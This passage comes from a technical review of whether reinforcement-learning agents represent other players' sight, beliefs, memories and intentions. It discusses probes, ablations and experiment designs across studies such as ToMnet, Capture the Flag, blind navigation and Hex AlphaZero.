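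Versions of ToMnet that never saw a swap during training made qualitatively the same predictions as versions that did. No training example could have taught them a rule specifically about swaps, so this resembles the second condition of the two-gate test. But a network might also get swaps right just from having learned how agents react to nearby and distant objects.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to predict the agents' beliefs. They added an output to each agent that reported where it believed the objects were, and used these reports as ToMnet's training targets. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents would change their reports after a visible swap but not after a hidden one. However, the reports didn't influence the agents' moves, and a player in a real game has no such access to its opponents' beliefs. ToMnet itself only watched the agents, and its predictions didn't affect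 what happened in the grid.

A more recent false-belief test shows why an agent's score before training matters. *ToM2Vec* (2026) trains agents to represent others' mental states as learned tokens. In an eight-cupboard version of the cooking game Overcooked, an agent watched two players follow a set pattern and was then asked what they believed. It scored 0.88 over 50 random seeds, but it had scored 0.74 before this training, so most of its success came from abilities it already had.

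### What another player can see

Aru and Vicente suggested the chimpanzee food task for reinforcement learning because it has a clear goal, obtaining food. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) ran it in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, with an agent that acts for itself and sees only part of its surroundings. The agent plays the subordinate in a grid world with one piece of food and a dominant animal that doesn't learn. It gains 1,000 points for eating the food if the dominant can't see the food, and loses 1,000 if the dominant can. It also loses 0.1 points for each step.

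The best agent took the food 93.4 per cent of the time when it was safe and left it alone 99.3 per cent of the time when it wasn't. This agent saw the grid from its own viewpoint and chose actions such as "forward" and "left". Agents that saw the grid as a fixed map, or chose actions such as "north" and "east", did worse.

These scores show that the agent combines the positions of the food and the dominant with the direction the dominant is facing. It could do this without representing what the dominant sees. The grid had no obstacles and the dominant's field of view covered 180 degrees, so the food was visible unless it was behind the dominant. Four rules would be enough, one for each direction the dominant can face, such as "If the dominant faces north and the food is north of it, stay away".

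The agent also had plenty of opportunity to learn such rules. It trained for 20 million steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, so it played at least 200,000 episodes. There were 26,400 possible starting positions from its viewpoint, so each came up more than seven times on average. The final test then covered all of them. Chimpanzees solved their version without training on the task, which is why Labash and colleagues call their agent's achievement "level 0" perspective taking. In the original chimpanzee experiments, barriers sometimes hid the food. Adding barriers for the first time in the test would show whether the agent had learned anything more general.

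Labash and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict from each layer whether the dominant could see the food. The probes succeeded in three of the four types of agent, and did better on the later layers than on the raw input. But in this task, the agent should stay away from the food exactly when the dominant can see it, so the probes could be detecting the agent's own decision rather than a representation of the dominant's view. Separating the two would take a task in which the same view calls for different actions, as with the guard that sometimes blocks a gate and sometimes flees.

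An input that helps a network learn what an opponent can see may also make it harder to learn how to act. Labash and colleagues trained some networks only to answer whether the dominant could see the food. Those given a fixed map exceeded 90 per cent accuracy after four passes through the data, while those given the agent's own viewpoint had reached only about 83 per cent after 20. In the full task, however, agents with a map learned much less well than agents with their own viewpoint, apparently because they struggled to turn what they saw into the right movements.

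### Hex positions that demand a concept

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used both probes and behavioural tests on the same agent, a version of AlphaZero trained to play the board game Hex. Two players take turns filling cells, one trying to connect the top and bottom of the board and the other the left and right sides. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program that explores possible continuations before each move.

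Hex players learn certain patterns by name. In a bridge, for example, two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them, and either cell would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the connection is safe. Lovering and colleagues studied nine such concepts. Some help a player connect pieces, and others identify cells that are useless to fill.

To test whether the network represents a concept, researchers trained linear probes to distinguish boards that contain the pattern from boards where the same pieces are scattered. They compared the results with probes trained on scrambled boards, in which every cell had moved to a random but fixed place. Scrambling keeps the information but destroys the patterns. For most concepts, the probes did better on the real boards, though the difference was less clear for useless cells.

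Lovering and colleagues then used behavioural tests to check whether the agent could use each concept. For each one, they created 100 positions in which the pattern decides the game. For a bridge, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the agent wins only if it fills the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win. For useless cells, they tested whether the agent avoided them as it played on against itself. It still filled them in 25 per cent of the tests.

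The agent may recognise useless cells despite this failure. When a player is certain to win, wasting a move doesn't change the result, and AlphaZero receives no reward for winning faster. The weaker probe results for these concepts suggest that the network represents them less well, as one would expect if they made little difference to its reward.

The successes also have a simpler possible explanation, which Lovering and colleagues point out. In every position that tested a helpful pattern, a player was about to complete a winning chain. An agent could therefore pass all of these tests by blocking the opponent's chain, without distinguishing a bridge from any other pattern. The tested agent's scores differed between concepts, so the patterns seem to matter somewhat, but the differences were small.

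An agent can also find the right move through search. A program that tries both replies to an attack on a bridge will find the winning one, even if its network has no representation of bridges. The training record supports this, since the full agent with search began to pass the tests before the network alone did, and behaviour began to improve before the probe results did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that search finds the concepts first and the network learns them later, because the network is trained to imitate the moves that search selects.

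The study included no intervention on the network, so it doesn't show that the ability depends on the representation. A researcher could test this by making the network represent a bridge that isn't there and checking whether it then plays as if two unconnected groups were safe.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

ToMnet predicted other agents without playing, while the food-seeking agent acted without making explicit predictions. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to predict what another agent will do *literal theory of mind*, and the ability to adapt to that agent by choosing good responses *functional theory of mind*.

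They measure the first by the share of correct predictions. For the second they use regret, which here means the reward an agent misses compared with the best possible response to its actual partner:

regret = Σ_*t* (*r**_*t* − *r*_*t*)

where *r*_*t* is the agent's reward in round *t* and *r**_*t* is what the best response would have earned.

The simplest experiment by Riemer and colleagues is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, while the best reply earns 1, so the regret of random play is 1 per round. Riemer and colleagues asked language models both to play and to predict the opponent's next move. They also calculated the regret each model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own prediction.

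| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2 predicted its opponent almost perfectly but played little better than chance. In another experiment, Llama-3 70B was told its opponent's next move, and its regret was still 0.238 per round, nearly three times that of the table-based learner.

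DeepSeek-R1, which was trained in step-by-step reasoning, showed the opposite pattern. It played very well but predicted poorly when asked. Its ability to adapt was also limited, and its regret rose to 0.906 against an opponent whose moves depended on the previous round. All these models are far weaker than those of late 2026, but their results still show that a model can be good at either playing or predicting without being good at both. A later section looks at how language models play against opponents whose beliefs are known.

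Newer tests try to measure the two together. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), one agent knows which of two boxes contains a reward and has to use movements, expressions and occasional messages to help or mislead another agent over ten rounds. The first agent has to influence what the other believes, not just answer questions about those beliefs.

Neither predicting an opponent's moves nor adapting to them shows that an agent has an internal model of the opponent. Riemer and colleagues say that they are describing behaviour, and that an agent can adapt perfectly without an explicit model. Their table-based learner, for example, chooses its own moves by tracking how well each has worked, and predicts the opponent's moves from a separate count of past ones. Against an opponent that always plays rock, it will soon settle on paper, and it would do so without the count.

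A rule change could distinguish a model of the opponent from a learned habit. Suppose an agent has been winning with paper for 50 rounds, and the researcher announces that rock now beats paper and loses to scissors. An agent that represents the opponent's next move as "rock", and uses this to choose its reply, can switch to scissors immediately. An agent that has only learned that paper wins will keep playing paper until it has lost a few rounds.

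## Do agents store past events?

Some agents that learn only from reward retain information for hundreds of steps. The clearest evidence comes from blind agents that navigate houses and have no opponent. The evidence is more limited for agents in competitive games, partly because their input often shows what they would otherwise have to remember.

### Events, summaries and supplied histories

Suppose an opponent in Capture the Flag raids the agent's base twice through the north door and once through the south door, and the agent then guards the north door. The agent's internal state may hold a record of each raid, including which door the opponent used. It may hold only a summary, such as that the opponent has used the north door once more than the south door. Or it may hold neither, if the agent's input includes a log of past raids that the network rereads at every step.

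An agent rarely needs a full record of past events to play well. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that an optimal policy depends only on a sufficient statistic of the history, such as the running sum in the example of the two opponent types.

Othello-GPT receives the history of moves as input, and language models can often look up an opponent's early moves in their own input. The agents in this section have recurrent memory, so any information they have about earlier steps must either be stored in that memory or still be visible in the current observation.

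### Probing the Capture the Flag agent

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and applied each at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. This produced the 200 features. For each feature, they trained a linear probe on the agent's recurrent state, using 4.5 million game situations, about as many as one player goes through in 1,000 games. They did not split situations from the same game between the training and test data.

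The agent reportedly represented the past particularly well. For example, a probe tested whether it represented the state "both flags are stray", meaning that both flags lie on the ground away from their bases. The probe's AUC was 91 per cent for this agent and 70 per cent for a baseline agent trained by self-play. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

The agent receives 15 observations per second, so 20 frames cover at most 1.3 seconds of a five-minute game. Some questions use words like "recently" to cover a slightly longer period, but most facts about the game change slowly. If both flags typically stay stray for ten seconds, then whenever they are stray now, there is an 87 per cent chance that they were already stray 1.3 seconds ago. A probe could therefore answer many questions about the past from information about the present alone.

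The comparison with the baseline doesn't isolate memory either. The baseline agent had a simpler recurrent network, trained without a population of partners and learned from a fixed reward scheme. It also played much worse. In a version of the game without opponents, teams of two baseline agents captured 9 flags per match on average, while teams of the main agent captured 37. Any of these differences could make a fact about the flags easier to read from the stronger agent's network.

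### What the current image reveals

Players see their team, their shield and the flag status on screen. If the display distinguishes a dropped flag from a carried one, a single image is enough to tell whether both flags are stray. The baseline agent received the same kind of image, so it may have scored lower only because its network made less use of the display.

Jaderberg and colleagues' analysis of their main agent suggests that it reads the on-screen information. They examined a neuron that indicates whether an opponent is holding a flag, and measured which parts of the image affected it most. At first these were the areas showing the opponent with the flag. After a player tagged the opponent and the flag returned to its base, the neuron became sensitive to the on-screen information instead.

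On indoor maps, the agent can also see what kind of room it is in, because the red base has red walls, the blue base has blue walls, empty rooms are grey and corridors are yellow. "Did I see my teammate recently?" is a better test of memory, but only when the teammate is no longer in view.

A raw-input baseline for this agent would be a small image-recognition network trained to answer the same questions from the current image alone. If that baseline also reached 91 per cent on stray flags, the probe's result would not be evidence of memory. Jaderberg and colleagues' comparison with an untrained copy of the agent's network doesn't show whether the current image alone is enough to reach that accuracy.

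### What the agent retrieves from memory

The agent also has an external memory, and researchers can observe which entries it reads. Jaderberg and colleagues recorded these reads on 1,000 randomly generated maps and compared them with random reads of places the agent had visited earlier in the game. By the end of training, the agent read entries written near its own base and just outside the opponent's more often than chance. In one example, it at first retrieved memories of its own path. Later in the same game, in almost the same situation, it retrieved a memory of entering the opponent's base.

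This is better evidence of stored events than the probes, because the entries come from particular earlier moments, some long before the agent reads them. However, it concerns places on the map, not anything an opponent did. It also doesn't show what the entries contain or whether the agent's moves depend on them. Jaderberg and colleagues write that the agent "presumably" uses them to find its way on unfamiliar maps.

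A later experiment shows that the design of an agent's memory affects how often it wins. Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the Capture the Flag training method but changed the agent's recurrent network. The agent won 50 per cent of games against scripted opponents with a single ordinary LSTM and 62 per cent with separate fast and slow memories. Adding a training objective that encouraged the agent to choose similar actions from recent observations alone and from long-term memory alone raised this to nearly 90 per cent.

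In other tasks, the same design helped most when the agent needed long-term memory, which is some evidence that the improvement doesn't only reflect better training. In one of these tasks, the agent sees an object and later has to pick a different one. Agents with this design earned an average reward of 65, compared with 35 for those with the ordinary LSTM. In a laser-tag task that mostly requires quick reactions, the two designs scored the same.

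This design wipes the fast memory at regular intervals, typically every 16 steps, or about once a second. Information from before the last wipe can affect the agent's decisions only through the slow memory, so that would be a convenient place to look for records of past events. Stooke and colleagues did not examine what the slow memory contained.

### How human testers beat the agents

Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, played repeatedly against the same pair of Capture the Flag agents on one complex map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours of practice, the testers were winning consistently. They had studied the agents' preferred routes, drawn maps and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25 per cent of games and drew 6.3 per cent, even after twelve hours of practice.

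The contest was an uneven test of memory because the testers could learn from hours of play while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Still, if the testers scored several times by the same route within a single game, an agent that remembered and used this could have started to guard that route. The agents evidently didn't adapt enough, but they may have stored the earlier captures without having learned to respond to them, since their training games rarely gave an opponent the chance to study one map for hours.

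### Navigation without sight

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, studied agents whose current observation reveals almost nothing about their surroundings. Each agent has to reach a point in a simulated house it has never been in. It receives the coordinates of the goal, its own position and heading relative to where it started, and its previous action. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop, and it has up to 2,000 steps.

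Removing vision makes this a cleaner test of memory. At a given position and heading, the agent's sensors give the same readings whether a wall or an open door is ahead, so anything it knows about the layout must come from earlier steps, such as an attempt to move forward that left its position unchanged. It can't have memorised the house in training, either. When Wijmans and colleagues instead trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned the shortest routes but never reached the goal in a new house.

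The blind agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time. This alone doesn't show that they use a map, because a simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits always got there, although it had to be told which way to turn at each wall. The program's routes were less efficient, scoring 46 per cent on a measure that compares a route's length with that of the shortest possible route, while the blind agents scored 62.9 per cent.

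Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the agents' memory reaches by repeatedly rebuilding it from only the last *k* observations. With *k* = 1, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until *k* was about 1,000, a span in which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

The test may exaggerate how much memory the task requires, because rebuilding an agent's memory puts it in an unusual state. It seems to have the memory of an agent that started partway through the journey, but it didn't choose its moves on that basis. Wijmans and colleagues also trained new agents with a fixed memory limit from the start. These did better than agents whose memory was cut only after training, but even with a limit of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could train, they did worse than agents with unlimited memory.

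### What the blind agents remember

The agents have no sensor for collisions, but a linear probe on their internal state detected with 98 per cent accuracy whether the last move had ended in one. A probe using only ten of the 3,072 activations reached 96 per cent. Detecting a collision requires only comparing the last two positions, so this is evidence of very short-term memory.

To test for longer-term information, Wijmans and colleagues had one agent travel from a starting point to a goal, then gave its final memory to a second agent starting the same journey. The second agent's routes scored 85.0 per cent for efficiency, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first agent's.

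The 22-point difference overstates the effect of the memory. The researchers left out journeys that the first agent failed to complete, and without these failures the first agent's score would be about 66 per cent (62.9/0.951). A fairer comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory, or with a memory produced by an untrained network taken along the same route. Second agents that started with the first agent's memory scored 13 points higher than either group.

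The second agent cut out detours and sometimes crossed spaces that the first agent had never entered, rather than just replaying the first agent's moves. The memory was equally useful for the return from the goal to the start. A list of past actions would not support this as easily, so the memory seems to contain information about the layout of the house.

However, the second agent had been trained to use transplanted memories, so the experiment resembles a probe. It shows that the memories contain the information and that it can guide navigation. The evidence that the original agents use their memory comes from the experiments that shortened it.

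Wijmans and colleagues also trained a network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory, limited to areas within 2.5 metres of its path. The overlap between the predicted and true plans, measured as the area they shared divided by the total area covered by either, averaged 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for untrained ones. Some of the detail came from the drawing network, which had learned what houses usually look like. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the network often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

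### Selective forgetting

The agents remember some parts of a journey better than others. In 216 journeys, Wijmans and colleagues marked every detour that roughly formed a loop. Of these journeys, 62 per cent contained at least one, and the average detour lasted 101 steps. The networks they trained to recover an agent's earlier positions from its memory were less accurate for positions on a detour. The agents seem to keep mainly what helps them get from the start to the goal.

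Their memory is therefore closer to a summary than a full record, but it still contains information about the path. The networks recovered where an agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when they received the memory from a different journey. Part of this difference may come from the agent's current position, which is in its input and makes some earlier positions more likely than others. A baseline using only the current input would show how much.

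The results for agents with a depth camera were mixed. An untrained network's memory scored slightly higher than a trained agent's on the floor-plan test (42.9 against 40.1 per cent), but the trained agent did better on another measure of accuracy (61.8 against 53.1 per cent). An agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them, so the results for blind agents may not apply to the Capture the Flag agent, which plays from images.

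### Remembering what is no longer true

A blind agent in a house has no opponent, and the walls never move. In a competitive game, a remembered position can be out of date within seconds, so the agent has to update its memories as well as keep them.

Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with two kinds of puzzle. In Endless T-Maze, a signal at the start of each corridor tells the agent which way to turn at the end, and each new signal cancels the last. In Color-Cubes, the agent has to find a cube of a given colour while other cubes jump to new places. In the hardest version it sees the new positions but not the colours, so it has to work out which cube moved.

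Agents with an ordinary LSTM replaced old information most reliably. Agents with more elaborate memory designs succeeded only under narrow conditions, and transformer-based agents often failed at anything beyond simple retention. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's advantage to its forget gates, which learn when to discard stored values. These puzzles resemble tracking an enemy army more than finding a route through a house does, but the cubes move at random rather than according to a plan.

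### Counting boxes in hide-and-seek

Researchers at OpenAI tested the memory of agents that had trained against opponents. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), one team hides and the other seeks in a simulated world with walls, ramps and movable boxes. The agents have an LSTM and receive no information about objects behind a wall or outside a 135-degree field of view. During training, the agents went through six phases of strategy, from chasing to building shelters and locking away anything the seekers could use to get in.

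In the object-counting test, an agent is fixed in place and watches six boxes move left or right at random until they disappear behind walls. Long after the last box has vanished, a small network uses the agent's LSTM state to predict how many went left. The agent doesn't learn during the test. Always answering "three" would be right 31 per cent of the time, because 20 of the 64 equally likely outcomes have three boxes on each side.

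The hide-and-seek agent did slightly worse at counting than an agent trained without an opponent, only to explore unfamiliar situations. Agents from the first phase of hide-and-seek did much better than either, but the ability disappeared in later phases. Baker and colleagues suspect that counting has little to do with skills such as navigation and tool use. This fits the earlier argument that a stronger player can have a poorer model where the missing information doesn't help it win.

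Other tests showed the opposite trend. In Lock and Return, the agent has to find a box, lock it and go back to where it started. Agents from the last phase of hide-and-seek did 20 per cent better than agents from the first. In Sequential Lock, the agent has to discover the right order for locking four boxes and remember which ones it has visited. Hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on both tasks than agents trained from scratch. This suggests that hide-and-seek was useful preparation, but all the agents received further training on these tasks, so the results don't show that hide-and-seek players could already remember this kind of information.

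Even an agent that counted perfectly might not store individual events. It could add one to a total whenever a box went left, and forget which box moved and when. None of these tests involved another player, so they don't show whether a seeker remembers where it last saw a hider.

### Resets, swaps and altered pasts

Three interventions could distinguish the possibilities in the two-door example. A researcher can change one past raid while keeping the agent's current input the same, reset the agent's memory just before it chooses a door, or swap its memory with that from another game. All three leave any log of raids in the agent's input unchanged. The table shows what to expect if the agent's choice depends on past raids.

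| Intervention | Agent stores the events | Agent stores a summary | Agent reads a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter one past raid | choice can change | choice can change if the summary does | no change |
| Reset the memory | information lost | information lost | no change |
| Swap memories between games | choice follows the memory | choice follows the memory | choice follows the log |
| Reorder the raids, same totals | choice can change | no change | no change |

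Only the last row can distinguish an agent that stores events from one that stores a summary, and only if the order of events matters, for example when some opponents alternate between doors. Even then, the agent might store a richer summary, such as the totals plus the last door used, so researchers can rule out particular summaries this way but not every possible one.

A swap can also show where the agent stores this information. Suppose the agent receives the same current input in two games, but guards the north door with probability 0.9 in the first, after mostly northern raids, and 0.2 in the second, after mostly southern ones. Replacing its entire memory in the first game with its memory from the second should lower the probability to 0.2. If replacing only the external memory lowers it to 0.55, the external memory accounts for half of the effect, since (0.9 − 0.55)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5.

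Tests that alter past events need an additional control, because irrelevant events can also affect an agent's choices. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) built ten games, including versions of Minesweeper and Tetris, each with a fully visible and a partly hidden variant. They measured how much small changes to each past observation would affect an agent's estimate of the value of its actions. In the fully visible variants, only the latest observation should matter. Yet for all seven memory designs they tested, observations from throughout the game influenced the estimate.

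Wang and colleagues also found that unfamiliar observations could contaminate an agent's memory and disturb its choices much later. So if altering a raid changes the agent's later choice, that alone doesn't show that the agent remembers the raid. As a control, the researcher should instead alter something irrelevant at the same moment, such as a wall decoration, and check that this has a smaller effect and doesn't send the agent to the other door.

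The most direct experiment on the Capture the Flag agent would be to erase the external-memory entries written at the base entrances and, in a separate run, the same number of other entries. If only the first erasure made the agent slower to find the bases, that would show that its navigation depends on those memories. A researcher could test its memory of opponents the same way, by erasing entries written during an enemy raid and checking whether the agent stops guarding the door the raiders used.

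## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning infer what other players intend?

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can represent where other players are and how they are moving, and interventions show that some of them act on this information. There is much less evidence that they infer what another player is trying to do before its moves reveal it. The closest experiment is a small one on a researcher's blog, and its result has several other possible explanations.

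### What an opponent has and what it will do

Knowing what an opponent has is different from knowing what it plans to do. In Stratego, an agent could identify every hidden piece correctly and still not foresee an attack on the left flank, because strong pieces there could be meant for attack or defence. The Indian Rummy probe concerned only what the opponent had.

Self-play gives an agent a shortcut from one to the other. If the opponent is a copy of the agent, the agent can predict its moves by running its own policy from the opponent's side. Suppose a hidden piece is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the agent's own policy advances strong pieces with probability 0.8 and weak ones with probability 0.2. When the opponent advances the piece, Bayes' rule makes it strong with probability 0.8. The chance that it advances again is then

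0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

This calculation needs no separate model of the opponent, because every number in it except the starting odds comes from the agent's own policy. A probe might still predict the opponent's next move from the agent's internal state.

The shortcut fails against players who behave differently from the agent. If an opponent bluffs by advancing weak and strong pieces alike with probability 0.8, an advance is no evidence of the piece's strength. The correct probability that the piece is strong stays at 0.5, and the correct probability of another advance is 0.8. An agent that relies on its own policy will keep making the same errors, while one with a separate model of the opponent could correct them after seeing enough bluffs. Researchers therefore need to test agents against unfamiliar opponents as well as copies of themselves.

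Sokota and colleagues built this shortcut into their Stratego program, Ataraxos. Before each move, its belief network generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. The program then plays out candidate moves under each arrangement, using its own policy to choose moves for both sides. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, although only Niemeijer could adapt over the 20 games. Programs of the same design also beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. A program evidently doesn't need to model how a particular opponent differs from itself to reach superhuman play, even when much of the information is hidden.

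### The three-corridor experiment

In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao (2026) tested whether an agent represents its partner's private goal. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and have to reach goals at the top through a left, centre or right corridor. Each agent knows only its own goal, and they are penalised if they collide at a bottleneck. The agents use a modified version of the network from the Sokoban agent that plans its own route.

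Cao trained linear probes to predict from one agent's internal state which corridor its partner was heading for. Cao scored them by F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds, and averaged the result over the three corridors. Guessing gives about 0.33. The score rose from 0.344 at the start of an episode to 0.903 by step five. The low initial score suggests that the agent's own goal gave no clue to its partner's.

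Cao then added the probe's direction for a corridor to the agent's internal state during play. The added vector was as large as the internal state itself, but it only slightly changed the probabilities of the agent's next move and had no lasting effect on its behaviour. Only the direction for the right corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random direction, at 1.35 times the size. Cao attributes this to the policy using a different direction from the one that best predicts the partner's goal, a problem that also affected some of the Sokoban edits.

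The task may also explain the weak effect. The agent has its own goal, so false information about its partner should matter mainly when their paths conflict, and then only by making the agent wait or go around. A more sensitive test would edit the state so that the partner seems to be heading for the agent's corridor, and count how often the agent waits.

Another approach studies naturally occurring mistakes instead of making edits. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving policies for predictions about surrounding vehicles and links errors in those predictions to the car's own planning. In the corridor game, a researcher could collect the episodes in which the probe predicts the wrong corridor for the partner and check whether the agent behaves as if its partner were going there.

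### Three confounds in the corridor result

The probe's high score may reflect only the partner's current position. On such a small grid, a partner that has moved five times may already be in its corridor or just below it, where the agent can see it. A baseline probe trained on the agent's raw input would show how well the partner's visible position predicts its goal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, whose method Cao adapted, included such baselines, but Cao reports none. A stricter test would score the probe only while the partner is still in the shared starting area.

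Both agents also use the same network weights, which Cao calls a massive confound. The partner therefore moves towards each goal just as the agent would, so the agent could interpret its partner's moves through its own policy, as in self-play. Sharing weights can't directly reveal the partner's private goal, because an agent's internal state still depends only on what that agent has observed. Training the two agents as separate networks would remove the sharing. Testing an agent with partners from other training runs, or with scripted partners that take unusual routes, would show whether it can interpret behaviour unlike its own.

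The partner also had no reason to conceal its goal, since walking straight to the right corridor served both agents. An opponent in a competitive game may delay, or feint towards one corridor before taking another. Rewarding the second agent for misleading the first would test whether the first can infer a plan that its opponent benefits from hiding.

Cao also tried the method on existing agents for the cooking game Overcooked. Adding a direction associated with dishes reduced the team's score by 20 points. But the network compresses the whole kitchen into 64 numbers, so Cao could not tell whether the edit had changed the agent's information about its partner, a dish or something else.

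### A chaser and an explorer with separate networks

*Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025) studied agents with conflicting goals. On a 10 × 10 grid, an explorer earns reward for visiting new squares, while a chaser tries to block the explorer by colliding with it. Each agent has its own recurrent network of 256 units and sees the other only within a 7 × 7 area.

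The researchers trained classifiers on the agents' activations. The classifiers did better than chance at detecting collisions and at telling whether the other player was approaching or escaping. The researchers also trained comparison agents that received no reward for collisions and no information about the other player's location. The classifiers could not detect the other player's behaviour from these agents' activations, which is unsurprising, since the agents couldn't see it.

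An "escape" in this study is a single move that takes the explorer further from the chaser's last position, and the researchers tested for it only while the explorer was in view. The result therefore concerns the explorer's individual moves and doesn't show that the chaser represents a longer-term plan.

The study's main subject was activity that the two networks have in common. For each pair of agents, the researchers looked for a weighted sum of one agent's activations and a weighted sum of the other's that rise and fall together. With *x* and *y* for the two agents' activations, they chose the weights *u* and *v*, each of length 1, to maximise

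cov(*u*·*x*, *v*·*y*)

They then repeated this to find further directions, each at right angles to those already found. They counted a direction as shared only if its match was stronger than at least 97.5 per cent of the matches they got after shifting one agent's record in time.

The researchers first applied this method to pairs of mice, recording from the prefrontal cortex while the animals interacted freely. Two mice shared about 30 per cent of the variation in their inhibitory neurons' activity, compared with about 5 per cent for excitatory neurons. Trained chaser and explorer agents also had shared directions. Agents trained without social rewards had almost none, even when they could see each other, so seeing the same scene was not enough to produce shared directions.

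The researchers could remove the shared activity from the agents, which they could not do in mice. They deleted the ten strongest shared directions from the chaser's activations just before the network computed its move. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away. In a control test, removing 25 random directions that accounted for about as much variation caused no significant decline.

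This is good evidence that the chaser uses activity related to the explorer, but the deleted directions may contain several kinds of information. Zhang and colleagues found that the other player's behaviour explained some of the shared activity that the agent's own behaviour did not. The same directions could also encode the chaser's next move, which would be related to the explorer's activity whenever the explorer reacts to being chased. Deleting information about that move would disrupt the chase even if it removed no information about the explorer. The random control doesn't rule this out, because directions with equal variation can differ greatly in how much they influence the next move.

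The explorer also had the same goal in every game, so the chaser had no need to infer one. A more informative experiment would combine this design with the private goals of the corridor game. If some explorers were trying to reach the north of the grid and others the south, a researcher could test whether the chaser's internal state distinguished them before their paths diverged, and whether deleting that difference stopped the chaser from cutting them off.

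### When to wait for a partner

*Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used more selective ablations to study cooperation. Two agents had to reach their own targets within two steps of each other. The targets moved between trials, so the agents couldn't succeed by timing alone. They learned to pause or step back when their partner was still far from its target. Removing the partner's position from the agents' input sharply reduced their successes, but had no effect on agents that earned rewards independently.

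The researchers identified two groups of units in the trained networks. "Proceed" units are most active when both agents are near their targets, and "hold" units when the agent is near its target but its partner is far away. Silencing the proceed units reduced the total number of attempts by 73 per cent. Silencing the hold units left the number of attempts almost unchanged but made more of them fail because the partner wasn't ready. Silencing random units had little effect, even with enough of them silenced to match the variation in the task-related units.

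The two ablations cause different and predictable mistakes, which reveal more about what the units do than a general drop in score would. They show that the agents use the partner's position to decide when to act. But the agents could see each other throughout, and a partner's goal was always to reach its target, so there was no hidden intention to infer.

*Learning to work with others*, a dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, describes agents whose networks had two attention heads. During training, one head came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings. These agents coped better with new social situations than agents with a single head. The specialisation of the heads shows which information the network selects, but not whether the network uses that information to infer the partner's goal.

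### Agents with a built-in model of others

Other researchers build a model of the other players into their agents. Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents beliefs about other agents' beliefs. In their terms, a zeroth-order belief is an ordinary belief state, and a first-order belief is a probability distribution over another player's zeroth-order beliefs.

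They show why this matters with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Player 1 can listen or open a door. Each time it listens, there is a 50 per cent chance of a growl that reveals the tiger's door. Player 2 hears whether there was a growl but not where it came from, and has to predict whether player 1 will open a door. A growl means that player 1 now knows where the tiger is and will open a door, even though player 2 still can't locate the tiger.

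The agents represent a belief by drawing samples from it. A single sample of player 1's belief is "left" half the time with or without a growl, so it can't help player 2. Ten samples distinguish the two cases. After a growl, all ten are "left" with probability 0.5, because player 1 is certain of one door or the other. After silence, that probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Agents solved the game when they learned from ten samples but failed when they learned from one.

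Moreno and colleagues also tested belief models in Running with Scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players walk around a grid collecting resources. A player does best by working out what its opponent is collecting and gathering whatever beats it. Part of the agent's network learned to predict how many rocks, papers and scissors the players had collected, using the true counts as training targets. Agents with this belief model earned more reward than agents with the same architecture that used both recurrent networks only to choose actions. Agents with first-order beliefs earned more than agents with only zeroth-order ones.

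The counts describe what an opponent has, although its strategy is easy to guess from them. Another version of the agent learned to predict the opponent's actions and observations instead, and did poorly. A model of an opponent therefore isn't necessarily useful. In this game, the researchers helped by choosing a prediction target they knew was important for the reward.

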